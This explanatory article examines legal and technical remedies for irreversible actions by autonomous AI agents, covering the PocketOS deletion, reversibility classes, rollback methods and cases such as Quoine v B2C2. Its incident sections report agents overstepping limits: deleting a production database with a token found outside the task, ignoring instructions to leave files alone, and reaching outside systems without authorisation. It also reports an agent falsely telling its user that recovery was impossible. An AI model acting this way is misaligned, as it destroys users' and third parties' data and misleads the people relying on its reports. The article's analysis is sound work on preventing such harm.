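# Remedies for irreversible actions taken by autonomous AI agents

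## What irreversible agent actions are and what a remedy can do

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps and carries them out through software tools, with limited human involvement. Agents delete files, send messages, move money and pass on information for the people who run them. Some of these actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody involved can fully undo their effects with the means available to them. A remedy is what the law gives a person whose right someone has violated or is about to violate. Engineers have their own repairs, such as backups, and in practice how much a court has to put right depends on how much those repairs can restore. An incident in April 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties in remedying irreversible actions.

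### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Most public information about its accident comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post that its founder, Jer Crane, published on X on 25 April 2026. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI developer Anthropic. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a problem with login credentials.

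The agent tried to get around the problem by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a string of characters that proves to an outside service that the sender may act, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete storage. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same place.

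The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Crane said that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

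Crane announced on the Sunday that the deleted data was back, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed it, as Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" of its customers' data against fires and hardware failures, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. The agent's request had set off a chain of deletions in Railway's own records, which made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway's dashboard had long held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but the API, which programs use to send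 requests, deleted at once. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to the API.

The accounts differ on several details. Leib's chronology implies that the deletion happened on Saturday, but Crane's post puts it on the afternoon of Friday 24 April, and both Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also give 24 April. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and then says the recovery came after two days. The 30 hours seem to be the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. Cooper and Crane both say that the recovery took 30 minutes, counted from when they were in touch with each other. Counting from that point makes the recovery look faster, since Crane's post says he alerted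 Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes a reply.

The details of the task, the credential problem, the nine seconds and the scenes at the rental counters all depend on Crane's account. Railway's account agrees with his on the request itself, the token the agent found on the user's machine, and the absence of any instruction to delete. Crane also published a text in which the agent, when he asked for an explanation, listed the safety rules it had broken. Newspapers called this a confession, but the law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI* rightly notes that an agent's account of its own reasoning is not evidence of that reasoning.

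### Irreversible for whom

For about two days, from Friday to Sunday, everyone at PocketOS had good reason to think the deletion was irreversible. Then someone found a copy of the data, which made recovery possible even though nothing about the agent's request had changed. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* attributes the company's survival to a copy at Railway that the agent could not reach. The OECD's AI incident register entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still describes significant data loss and does not mention the recovery.

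Another Railway customer fared worse. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API operation on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and asked for any copy Railway might have. An employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The thread then closed automatically. If Abdelwahab's description of the disaster backups was already true on 13 April, a usable copy may have existed then too, and the two outcomes may have differed because of who looked for one.

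After the PocketOS recovery became known, docrocket-mad, the owner of a business database, asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command inside the database had deleted bookings, customer records and financial records. The reply pinned as the solution turned the request down. PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which was an infrastructure-level event for Railway. In this case the volume was intact and the database had executed a valid command, which Railway could not roll back unless the customer had made backups. The customer had copied the database's files before restarting it, and began reconstructing the data from its log of changes. The customer ended by complaining that Railway's blog post had implied more protection than there was.

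An act that looks the same from outside can be reversible for one victim and irreversible for another, depending on whether a copy exists, how recent it is, and whether the person who holds it knows about it and is willing to use it. An agent about to delete something usually has none of this information, and often its user does not either.

A second qualification is that a full technical recovery can still leave a loss for which money is the only remedy. Railway restored the data, but the rental firms had already turned to emergency manual work that Saturday, and Crane had expected weeks of reconciling payment records with a database that no longer included newer customers.

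### Other deletions, and what came back

In 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business network SaaStr. Replit's chief executive called it "unacceptable", according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. The agent deleted the database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and then told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to a recorded earlier state) was impossible. Bristows point out that this was false. The data was recoverable, but a user who believed the agent might never have tried to recover it.

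Alexander Antipov (2026) reported on the Russian security site SecurityLab, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. In that case, from July 2026, the backups were incomplete and the developer recovered only part of the data.

A loss in September 2026 appears to have been nearly total, though the evidence is thin. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of a project used for testing fixes away from the working files. Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) reports that the agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror, so it wrote its own script to clear out the old copy. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, links that look like ordinary folders but lead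 to another place on the disk, and the script followed them into the live project. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the developer's work. It also damaged the local history kept by Git, the program that records earlier versions of files, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone, and that Git could still list thousands of file names afterwards but no longer had their contents. These accounts all rely on one Reddit post, which its author or the site has since deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

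Irreversible agent actions can also harm people who are not software developers. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished television season. The production lost months of editing, and the show could not air.

A good enough copy would have repaired most of the damage in each of these cases, but for some agent actions no copy helps. According to Bristows, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in July 2026 and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. Because of their instructions, the models had operated on the false assumption that they had no internet connection. A backup can restore data that an agent has deleted, but it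 can't undo an agent's access to data it has already read, or recall a message that someone has already opened.

News stories are a poor basis for estimating how often agents act irreversibly, because a deletion that somebody quietly restores isn't reported. They are more useful for learning where the chance of recovery came from, and it did not come from the agent in any of them.

### Tool calls and the parties

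A language model on its own only produces text. A product such as Cursor adds software that runs certain pieces of that text as instructions to open a file, execute a command or send a request. A single request to outside software is a tool call. The tool call that deleted PocketOS's database contained a Railway web address, the token, the name of an operation (volumeDelete) and a volume identifier. Railway's system checked the token and ran the operation. Abdelwahab writes that it would have done exactly the same for a person at a command line or an automated script.

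Whether a safeguard can block an action depends on where it sits in this chain. PocketOS had written safety rules into its project's configuration, and the agent's own text afterwards cited a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Such a rule is part of the model's input, so it may make a deletion less likely but cannot block one. A token's permissions can block a deletion because the outside service checks them regardless of what the model produces. Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted in this way. Crane says that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project and environment, but that this one covered the whole account and the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. If that is right, a token limited to the staging environment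 would probably have saved the database. But the three kinds of token Abdelwahab describes differ in how much of an account they open, and none is limited to one type of operation, so Crane could not have created the domains-only token he thought he had.

Four kinds of party are involved in an agent's actions. The provider supplies the agent; here, Anthropic supplied the model and Cursor's maker supplied the product. The deployer, here PocketOS, runs the agent for its own purposes. The user gives it instructions, and in a small company the user and deployer are often the same people. Third parties are affected by the agent without having chosen it. They include the rental firms, which had chosen PocketOS's software but not its coding tools, and the drivers at their counters. Railway fits none of these descriptions, but it was best placed to undo the harm because it ran the service the agent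 called and held the only recent copy.

People immediately disagreed about who was to blame. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, while Computing reports that many users on X blamed a company that had let an agent access live data. The law of remedies has to answer that question because someone has to pay for the loss.

### Restoring, compensating, forbidding, deterring

Restoration means putting things back as they were rather than paying for the difference. Most victims of a deletion want restoration, and Crane got it for his data. A court can order a party to return something, but its order cannot bring back a file if no copy survives.

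Damages, the money a court awards for a loss, can cover what restoration leaves out, such as the working hours the rental firms lost that Saturday, if the victim can prove the loss and the liable party can pay. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

An injunction is a court order to do something or refrain from doing it. Courts commonly reserve injunctions for irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money would not adequately repair. An irreversible action can cause harm that money does repair. For example, if an agent pays a stranger who spends the money and disappears, nobody can reverse the payment, but someone else can fully compensate the victim by paying the same sum. Publishing a patient's medical file is also irreversible, but money would not adequately repair the harm.

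Deterrence works by changing what people do beforehand. A company that expects to pay for its agent's deletions has a reason to buy backups and restrict tokens. The agent owns nothing it could lose in a judgment, so the pressure has to fall on the companies and people around it. Publicity can also create that pressure before a court is involved. Railway changed its API within days of a post that drew more than 6.8 million views. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no comparable response from Cursor or Anthropic, which suggests that public embarrassment is an uneven substitute for liability.

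Timing separates these four more sharply for agents than for people. A court can't issue an order in nine seconds, and a supervisor won't read a log within 103 seconds, so forbidding an agent's act mostly means forbidding it in advance, through permissions that a service enforces. Three of the five changes Crane demanded from the industry would stop a deletion before it happens: confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, narrower tokens, and enforcement outside the model's instructions. The other two, separate backups and published recovery times, matter after a deletion, but somebody has to arrange them beforehand.

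Even a claim for damages needs preparation. Bristows warn that killing a misbehaving agent's process, the quickest way to stop it, can destroy the working memory that shows what it was doing and would be evidence for a later claim. They advise building the stopping mechanism to save that record first. They also want organisations to decide in advance how to unwind a completed transaction and who pays if an outsider has to help.

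Railway's 48-hour delay comes after the agent has acted but before the data is lost. A volume that an agent deletes on a Friday afternoon now survives until Sunday afternoon. Crane had noticed the deletion within ten minutes, far less time than the delay allows.

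## When software can undo an agent's action

In automated planning, an older branch of AI research, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. *POLAR* (2026), a system that screens agents' tool calls before they run, builds on this definition. By this definition, the PocketOS deletion was reversible all along, though only Railway could reverse it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, ask what a particular actor can restore with the authority it already has. They set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the full earlier state, in a version history or a copy made before the action. The actor must be able to write that state back without another person's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

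Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. In the PocketOS case, the second failed. An audit log may record every value a database ever held without giving an agent permission to restore them. Someone who publishes a document by mistake and takes it down an hour later has the old version of the page and full control over it, but people may have read the document in the meantime.

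### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, by what a successful call leaves behind. They also tried one or two existing tools from each class on small artificial files and databases.

R0 means no effect. The example given is a tool that displays the changes waiting to go into the next version of a project in Git, without changing anything itself.

An action labeled R1 is restorable, meaning it meets all three conditions. Recording a new version in Git (a "commit") is labeled R1 because a standard command can undo it. The command worked in ordinary cases, but when the project was halfway through merging two lines of work, it restored the files and lost the markers Git uses to track an unfinished merge. The R1 label therefore needed a condition that nobody had written down.

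An action is R2, or compensable, if a known further action reaches a state that the user accepts as equivalent to the original, and there is a known limit on the resources this takes. Creating a database table is R2 because deleting the table undoes it almost completely. With one common setting, the database program SQLite keeps an empty bookkeeping table afterwards, but hardly anyone would mind.

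An action is classed as R3, or hard to recover, when recovery needs a person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort. The class also includes changes to access rights, credentials and physical objects. The tested example is a Git command that clears the list of changes waiting for the next commit. If a developer had put one version of a file on that list and then kept editing, adding the file again after the command listed the newer version and did not restore the earlier one to the list.

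R4, the irreversible class, covers disclosure, destruction without a copy, and anything else that nobody can recall or compensate for. One R4 tool runs any command that changes a SQLite database. It makes each change permanent before it reports back, so a later cancel command has no effect. Yet when the researchers saved the old values first, they could restore them. The R4 rating describes the tool on its own, so a company that reliably saves the old values can justify a lower class for it, but not for a disclosure.

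Waghmare and Sufi would let an agent take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it reports them. R2 actions need a person's approval or a budget approved in advance, R3 actions need approval each time, and an agent should never take R4 actions on its own. A tool that nobody has classified counts as R4.

A tool's name is often not enough to determine whether its action can be undone. The researchers classified closing a browser tab as R3, then tested whether reopening the tab restored a half-written draft. The versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

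### Testing the labels

The classes come with a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Waghmare and Sufi rated 333 of the tools R0, 115 R4, and the remaining 88 in the three classes between. More than half of the tools that change anything got R4, the most severe rating. The ratings are draft judgments, made with AI assistance, about the broadest thing each tool can do. The registry also counts each tool once, however often agents use it, so the counts don't measure what share of agents' actions is irreversible.

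The protocol lets toolmakers attach hints that a tool is read-only, is destructive, or reaches the outside world. The researchers translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could find them, and the result differed from the registry for 118. Some of these mismatches are artefacts, because no combination of hints translates into R2, so every R2 tool with hints counts as a mismatch. Others look more serious, such as the ten tools that carried a read-only hint although the registry rates them irreversible. If a company required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the registry would change whether 61 tools needed approval. Nobody has established whether the hints or the registry are correct in these cases, so the 118 mismatches can't be counted as errors in either.

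A review of 150 sampled tools gave the registry's ratings little support. Sufi, one of the two authors, settled on ratings for 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. The review was not independent. For 139 of the ratings, Sufi approved an AI system's proposals in batches, and at least one proposal overlooked an option that lets a search tool write a file. The sample also deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate does not apply to the whole registry.

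Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. At the two ends, R0 and R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with 17 of 80 in the three classes between them. The review left only one of the 31 tools that the registry calls restorable in that class. People can apparently agree on which actions are harmless and which are irreversible, but they disagree about who counts as an outside observer and who would carry out the recovery. Those questions decide whether an action belongs in R1 or R3.

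The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see where a gate based on the classes would have paused for approval. Some of the runs contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. Once an agent had read data in a session, the gate also treated any call that could carry data out as R4 unless its destination was on an approved list. In 29 runs, the researchers could tie a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have paused before all 29 of these actions, while a simple rule that asks before every write would have caught 18. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the gate would have paused 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule.

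All 11 additional catches came from treating a request for a web page as a possible leak, since the requested address can contain data. When the researchers treated these requests as ordinary reading, the count fell back to 18. The replay therefore supports the rule about web requests more than it supports the five classes. It does not show that the gate would have prevented harm, because the recording doesn't include what a user would have answered or what the agent would have done next. The classes also did not reduce how often users were interrupted.

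### Snapshots and a colleague's later work

A snapshot is a complete copy of a file, database or disk at one moment. Vanlightly's *Remediation* lists snapshots alongside other older techniques from data systems: backups that the agent can only read, versioned data that nothing overwrites, and journals that log each operation before it happens. All of them have to be in place before the agent makes a mistake.

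The record must also be independent of the agent. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, the agent proceeded as if it had worked, and each move to the missing folder destroyed a file. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in the folder that had never existed. An undo procedure that relied on the agent's account of its actions would have failed in the same way.

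Restoring even a perfect snapshot can erase work that other people did after it was taken. Suppose an agent wrongly changes the refund period in a shared file, and then a colleague correctly changes the closing time in a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit would undo both changes.

| Version of the file | Refund paragraph | Hours paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's edit | 14 days | Closes at 5 |
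| After the agent's edit | 40 days | Closes at 5 |
| After the colleague's edit | 40 days | Closes at 6 |
| Snapshot restored | 14 days | Closes at 5 |
| Three-way merge | 14 days | Closes at 6 |

Restoring the snapshot corrects the refund period but also discards the colleague's new closing time without warning. A three-way merge avoids this by comparing the first three versions in the table. The agent's edit is the difference between the first and second versions, and the colleague's is the difference between the second and third. Because the two edits change different lines, the merge can reverse the agent's and keep the colleague's.

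Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of case on four files. In all four, restoring the snapshot erased the later work, while the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later work. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve. This protects the colleague's work but leaves the mistake in the file until someone fixes it. Waghmare and Sufi made the edits one after another, so their tests don't cover two people saving at the same time.

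A merge also compares text without regard to its meaning. If the colleague had added a sentence that relied on the 40-day figure to the second paragraph, the merge would have kept that sentence.

The same problem occurs outside text files. In another test, an agent created a database table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action destroyed the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have passed. In Git, after a colleague had added a commit, a command to step back one version removed the colleague's commit from the project's latest history and left the agent's in place.

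### Compensating actions in reverse order

Many actions take place in systems that an agent's owner can't copy. An airline will not restore its reservation system to yesterday's state because one customer's agent made a mistake, but it will usually cancel a booking. The cancellation is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The method goes back to 1987, when the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into small steps and pairing each step with an action to offset it. They called this arrangement a saga.

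*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), adapts sagas to agents. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car, which leaves the customer paying for a trip that can't go ahead. RAC sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call with its inputs and result. When a call fails, RAC first tries again if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it goes through the log backwards, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The log has to include results because cancelling the flight requires the confirmation reference that the airline returned.

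Undoing steps in reverse order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens a customer account and makes a purchase through it, closing the account first may leave a purchase that nobody can cancel. The undo sequence is hard to work out in advance because agents choose their steps as they go. RAC reconstructs it afterwards from the log.

RAC learns which action offsets which from the tool's description or from the developer, and asks a language model if both are missing. If it still finds nothing, it assumes the tool had no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it is dangerous, and it is the opposite of Waghmare and Sufi's rule that an unknown tool counts as irreversible. If an agent had also emailed the customer's employer about the trip, it could get a report of a complete rollback even though the employer still had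 the email.

In tests on two benchmarks, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better than systems that leave recovery to a language model, both in time and in the amount of text the model processed. These figures don't measure how closely cancelling a flight restores the customer's original position, which depends on the airline's fee and whether the seat is still available at the old price.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) ranks compensation below prevention for irreversible payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions. It also discusses how a dropped connection during a payment can leave the agent's side unable to tell whether the payment failed or only its confirmation did. Paying again may then result in a double payment, and a refund claim may be for money that never left. The proposed system keeps counting such a payment against the agent's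 budget until the outcome is known.

Restoring the agent itself to an earlier saved state doesn't avoid this problem. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that a restored agent tends to word its requests differently the second time, so checks for duplicates miss them.

### Delayed execution

The third method is to hold an action back until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (2026) describes software that handles each tool call according to how well it can be undone. Reversible calls, such as database edits and refundable purchases, run at once, and the software compensates for them in reverse order if the task fails. Changes to local files wait in a holding area that the software can discard. Emails, money transfers and physical actions wait in a queue. The software tells the agent that the action is queued and carries it out only when the whole task is committed, meaning declared final. In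 a travel booking, for example, the reservations would go through immediately and the confirmation emails would wait.

*Cordon* (2026) similarly distinguishes changes inside a system, which the software can roll back, from effects visible outside it, which the software has to delay, audit or compensate for. Before releasing an outside effect, the software has to check whether the action is still pending, whether the agent is authorized to take it, and whether the information behind it is sound.

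Holding an action back avoids the weaknesses of undoing it, since nothing has happened yet, but it has practical limits. An agent that needs a reply to an email before it can continue can't leave that email queued until the task is finished. Developers also have to classify each tool correctly, because a transfer marked as an ordinary database edit will run immediately. And if the agent completes the wrong task without an error, the queue still releases every action. A delay that continues after the agent has finished, like Railway's, can catch some of those mistakes.

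### How little of this exists

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that carry memory and other records from one task to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 27 offer some form of rollback. None reports how often recovery succeeded after a failure or what resources it required.

The count of 27 is uncertain. When a second person labelled a sample of the works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. The count also combines three abilities: correcting an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Someone who has lost money or data needs the last of these, which Ding and colleagues say is rarer than the total suggests. They do not claim to have found every relevant work, but they searched specifically for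 rollback, so a careless search is unlikely to explain the shortage.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, got a similar result from 63 public documents, including research papers, technical manuals and governance frameworks. Forty of them clearly showed how agents use tools, and two clearly showed a means of recovery. These counts cover only published information, and companies may well have recovery systems that few customers know of, like Railway's disaster backups. But a user deciding whether to give an agent access to a live system has only the published information.

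### The case for shared rollback infrastructure

So far each company decides for itself what it will undo and for whom. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes making rollback part of a wider set of shared systems outside the agents, as traffic lights are separate from drivers. Rollback infrastructure would consist of a mechanism that voids or reverses an action and a way for the people concerned to request it.

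Banks already void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies take down posts. Chan and colleagues expect agents to increase the demand for such reversals, particularly if attackers hijack them often, and see a need for similar systems in areas that have none. With such systems, two strangers might let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if a neutral monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Rollback is also useful from the first adopter onwards, unlike a common language for agents, which only helps once others use it.

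Those who would have to reverse an agent's action may not want to. An online shop can't predict how much stock it needs if it doesn't know how many orders will be reversed, and somebody has to pay for checking the reversal requests. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits outweigh these costs, as US law does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent card charges.

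Chan and colleagues' more fundamental worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. If rollback is easy to get, developers have less reason to build good oversight into their agents and users have less reason to watch them, while whoever runs the rollback system pays for the resulting mistakes. Chan and colleagues propose borrowing a solution from insurance and offering rollback only to users who pay a premium, a deductible (a fixed first part of each loss) or a share of the cost.

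That would give users a reason to be careful, but it would affect developers only indirectly unless the price depended on which agent the user chose. The paper raises a similar idea as an open question, asking whether access to rollback could depend on a measure of the agent's reliability. Such a measure would need the data on failures and recoveries that Ding and colleagues looked for and did not find.

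### Sent messages and disclosed data

None of these methods can recall information from a person who has read it. Waghmare and Sufi rate any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. Shi and DiFranzo describe a rollback that repairs a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public. A compensating action can add a correction or a request to delete, but its effect depends on the recipient. A leaked password is a partial exception because changing it makes the leaked copy useless, provided nobody has used it first.

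Chan and colleagues are too hopeful when they include leaks of sensitive information among the unintended actions that a standard undo process could address. Taking down a leaked file limits how many more people see it, which may be enough if nobody has opened it yet, but it does nothing about those who already have it.

Of the three techniques, only delay works for messages, and only until the message is sent. The software must also recognise that an action discloses information, which is difficult. A request for a web page can leak data through the address, as the replayed attacks showed. An edit to a shared record may trigger an automatic email to everyone who follows it. Waghmare and Sufi rate such an edit by whether the record can be restored and disregard the email, but they concede that the boundary between a deliberate disclosure and an incidental notice needs clearer guidance.

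Software can hold an agent's payments in a queue before sending them. If a payment still goes to the wrong account, the money can be returned, but the agent and its owner lack the authority to take it back. A bank or a court may have that authority.

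## When the law can reverse an agent's contract or payment

Courts have two main ways of undoing a transaction. Rescission cancels a contract and makes each side return what it received. If a purchasing agent orders office chairs because the seller lied about them, the buyer can rescind, send the chairs back and recover the price. Restitution of a mistaken payment returns money that the recipient had no right to receive. If the agent pays the seller's invoice twice, the buyer can claim the second payment back without showing that the seller did anything wrong, and usually even if the buyer was careless.

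Under the defence of change of position, a recipient can keep money to the extent that they honestly relied on having it. A seller that gave its staff a bonus out of the unexpected surplus may have this defence, but one that only paid its usual rent does not, because it would have paid the rent anyway. The law also protects innocent third parties. If a fraudster tricks an agent into selling a van and resells it to an honest buyer before anyone rescinds the first sale, the buyer generally keeps the van, and the original owner has only a claim for money against the fraudster.

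Software and courts lose the ability to reverse a transaction at about the same point. Under Waghmare and Sufi's test, software can no longer restore the original state exactly once an outsider has acted on the changed state. Courts can go slightly further, because a judge can order someone who has only received money to return it. Once honest people have spent or resold what they received, judges usually let the transaction stand and award damages instead.

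### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) applied these rules to trades that no human had seen. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so the program stopped placing orders. Quoine had made about 98% of the market-making trades, and without its orders the exchange slowly ran out of offers.

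By the night of 19 April, so few offers remained that the exchange's software miscalculated the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, and classed them as at risk of not repaying. It began buying ether for them with bitcoin at the best price available. B2C2, a trading firm with offers on the exchange, used software that normally based its prices on other people's orders, but its director, Maxime Boonen, had set it to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each if the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. One of the two customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account when the exchange sold about 3,000 on its behalf.

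Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back out of B2C2's account. Its control of the database made the rollback easy, but it had no right to do it. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". A risk warning elsewhere on its website reserved a power to cancel trades at aberrant prices, but the judges held that Quoine had not given customers enough notice for the warning to be part of the contract. They also refused to read in an unwritten power to reverse abnormal trades, because it would have contradicted the written term.

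Quoine's main defence was that the trades rested on a mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows about the mistake. The standard example is a 2005 case in which a website offered printers worth S$3,854 for S$66 and buyers who realised the error ordered hundreds. If the other side only ought to have known, a court can still set the contract aside, but only if there is also evidence of improper conduct.

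Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five judges chose that of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could trace what it did to what he had intended. They asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would also have counted. The judges accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in abnormal conditions, and that he knew nothing of Quoine's failure. He emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6.15 the next morning, after the contracts had been made.

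The majority added that the two customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trade. Quoine's argument from unjust enrichment, the principle behind restitution, also failed, because a recipient is entitled to keep what a valid contract gives them.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. B2C2 had recognised a breakdown almost at once, so he thought it could not fairly keep the bitcoin. He would have made the contracts voidable (valid until rescinded) rather than void from the start, because B2C2's software might have resold the bitcoin to an honest buyer, and a court could then refuse to rescind.

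Mance's test seems closer to what most traders would consider fair, but he also thought nobody had suggested that a reversal would harm B2C2. That is hard to reconcile with a finding in the trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). B2C2's software had begun selling bitcoin immediately to reduce its risk, and had sold slightly under a third of the proceeds, roughly 1,000 bitcoin, on nine exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Software can rely on a mistaken payment in this way before anyone notices the mistake, while a person might take days to do so.

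B2C2 asked the trial court to make Quoine deliver the bitcoin itself. The judge, Simon Thorley, refused because bitcoin's price had risen substantially since 2017 and Quoine would have had to buy at the new price. B2C2 was a market maker and had started selling straight away, so it had little claim to gains that only a long-term investor would have made. Thorley also rejected the argument that bitcoin was too volatile for damages to work, since courts often value volatile assets. He left B2C2 to claim damages, to be assessed at a later hearing. Thorley had also found that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. The Singapore Court of Appeal overturned that finding and left open whether anyone can hold bitcoin on trust.

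The programmer test fits today's agents badly because a language model can respond differently to the same input, and no programmer chose the price it offers. Thorley confined his reasoning to deterministic programs and expected the law to develop for AI that might be said to have a mind of its own. The appeal judges also referred to the knowledge of the person running the algorithm, who for an AI agent would probably be the deployer or user.

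Suppose a shopping agent finds the S$66 printers, logs that the price must be an error, and buys fifty. Under the majority's approach, the user may be able to keep them, unless the user had told the agent to look for errors or found out about the mistake before the purchase. Mance would cancel the sale, because any reasonable buyer would have recognised the mistake. His approach seems better suited to agents, because it does not reward people for knowing little about what their software does.

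### Trades that exchanges cancel

Quoine could have avoided the dispute by including a clause that let it reverse abnormal trades. Thorley noted that other platforms had this power and that Quoine added it in September 2017. He also listed safeguards that would have prevented the trades, including a limit on abnormal prices and a check that customers owned the bitcoin the exchange was selling.

When share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, US stock exchanges already had the power to cancel trades. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the collapse. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities and let trades below the 60% threshold stand.

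Cancelling only the extreme trades can hurt people who relied on them. Suppose a share was worth $40 before the crash, and a trader bought it at $10 and resold it at $30. The exchange cancels the purchase because it was 75% below the earlier price, but the resale was only 25% below and stands. The trader now has to buy a share for about $40 to deliver the one sold for $30, which turns an apparent $20 profit into a loss of about $10. Regulators approved fixed thresholds a few months later so that traders would know in advance which trades were safe from cancellation.

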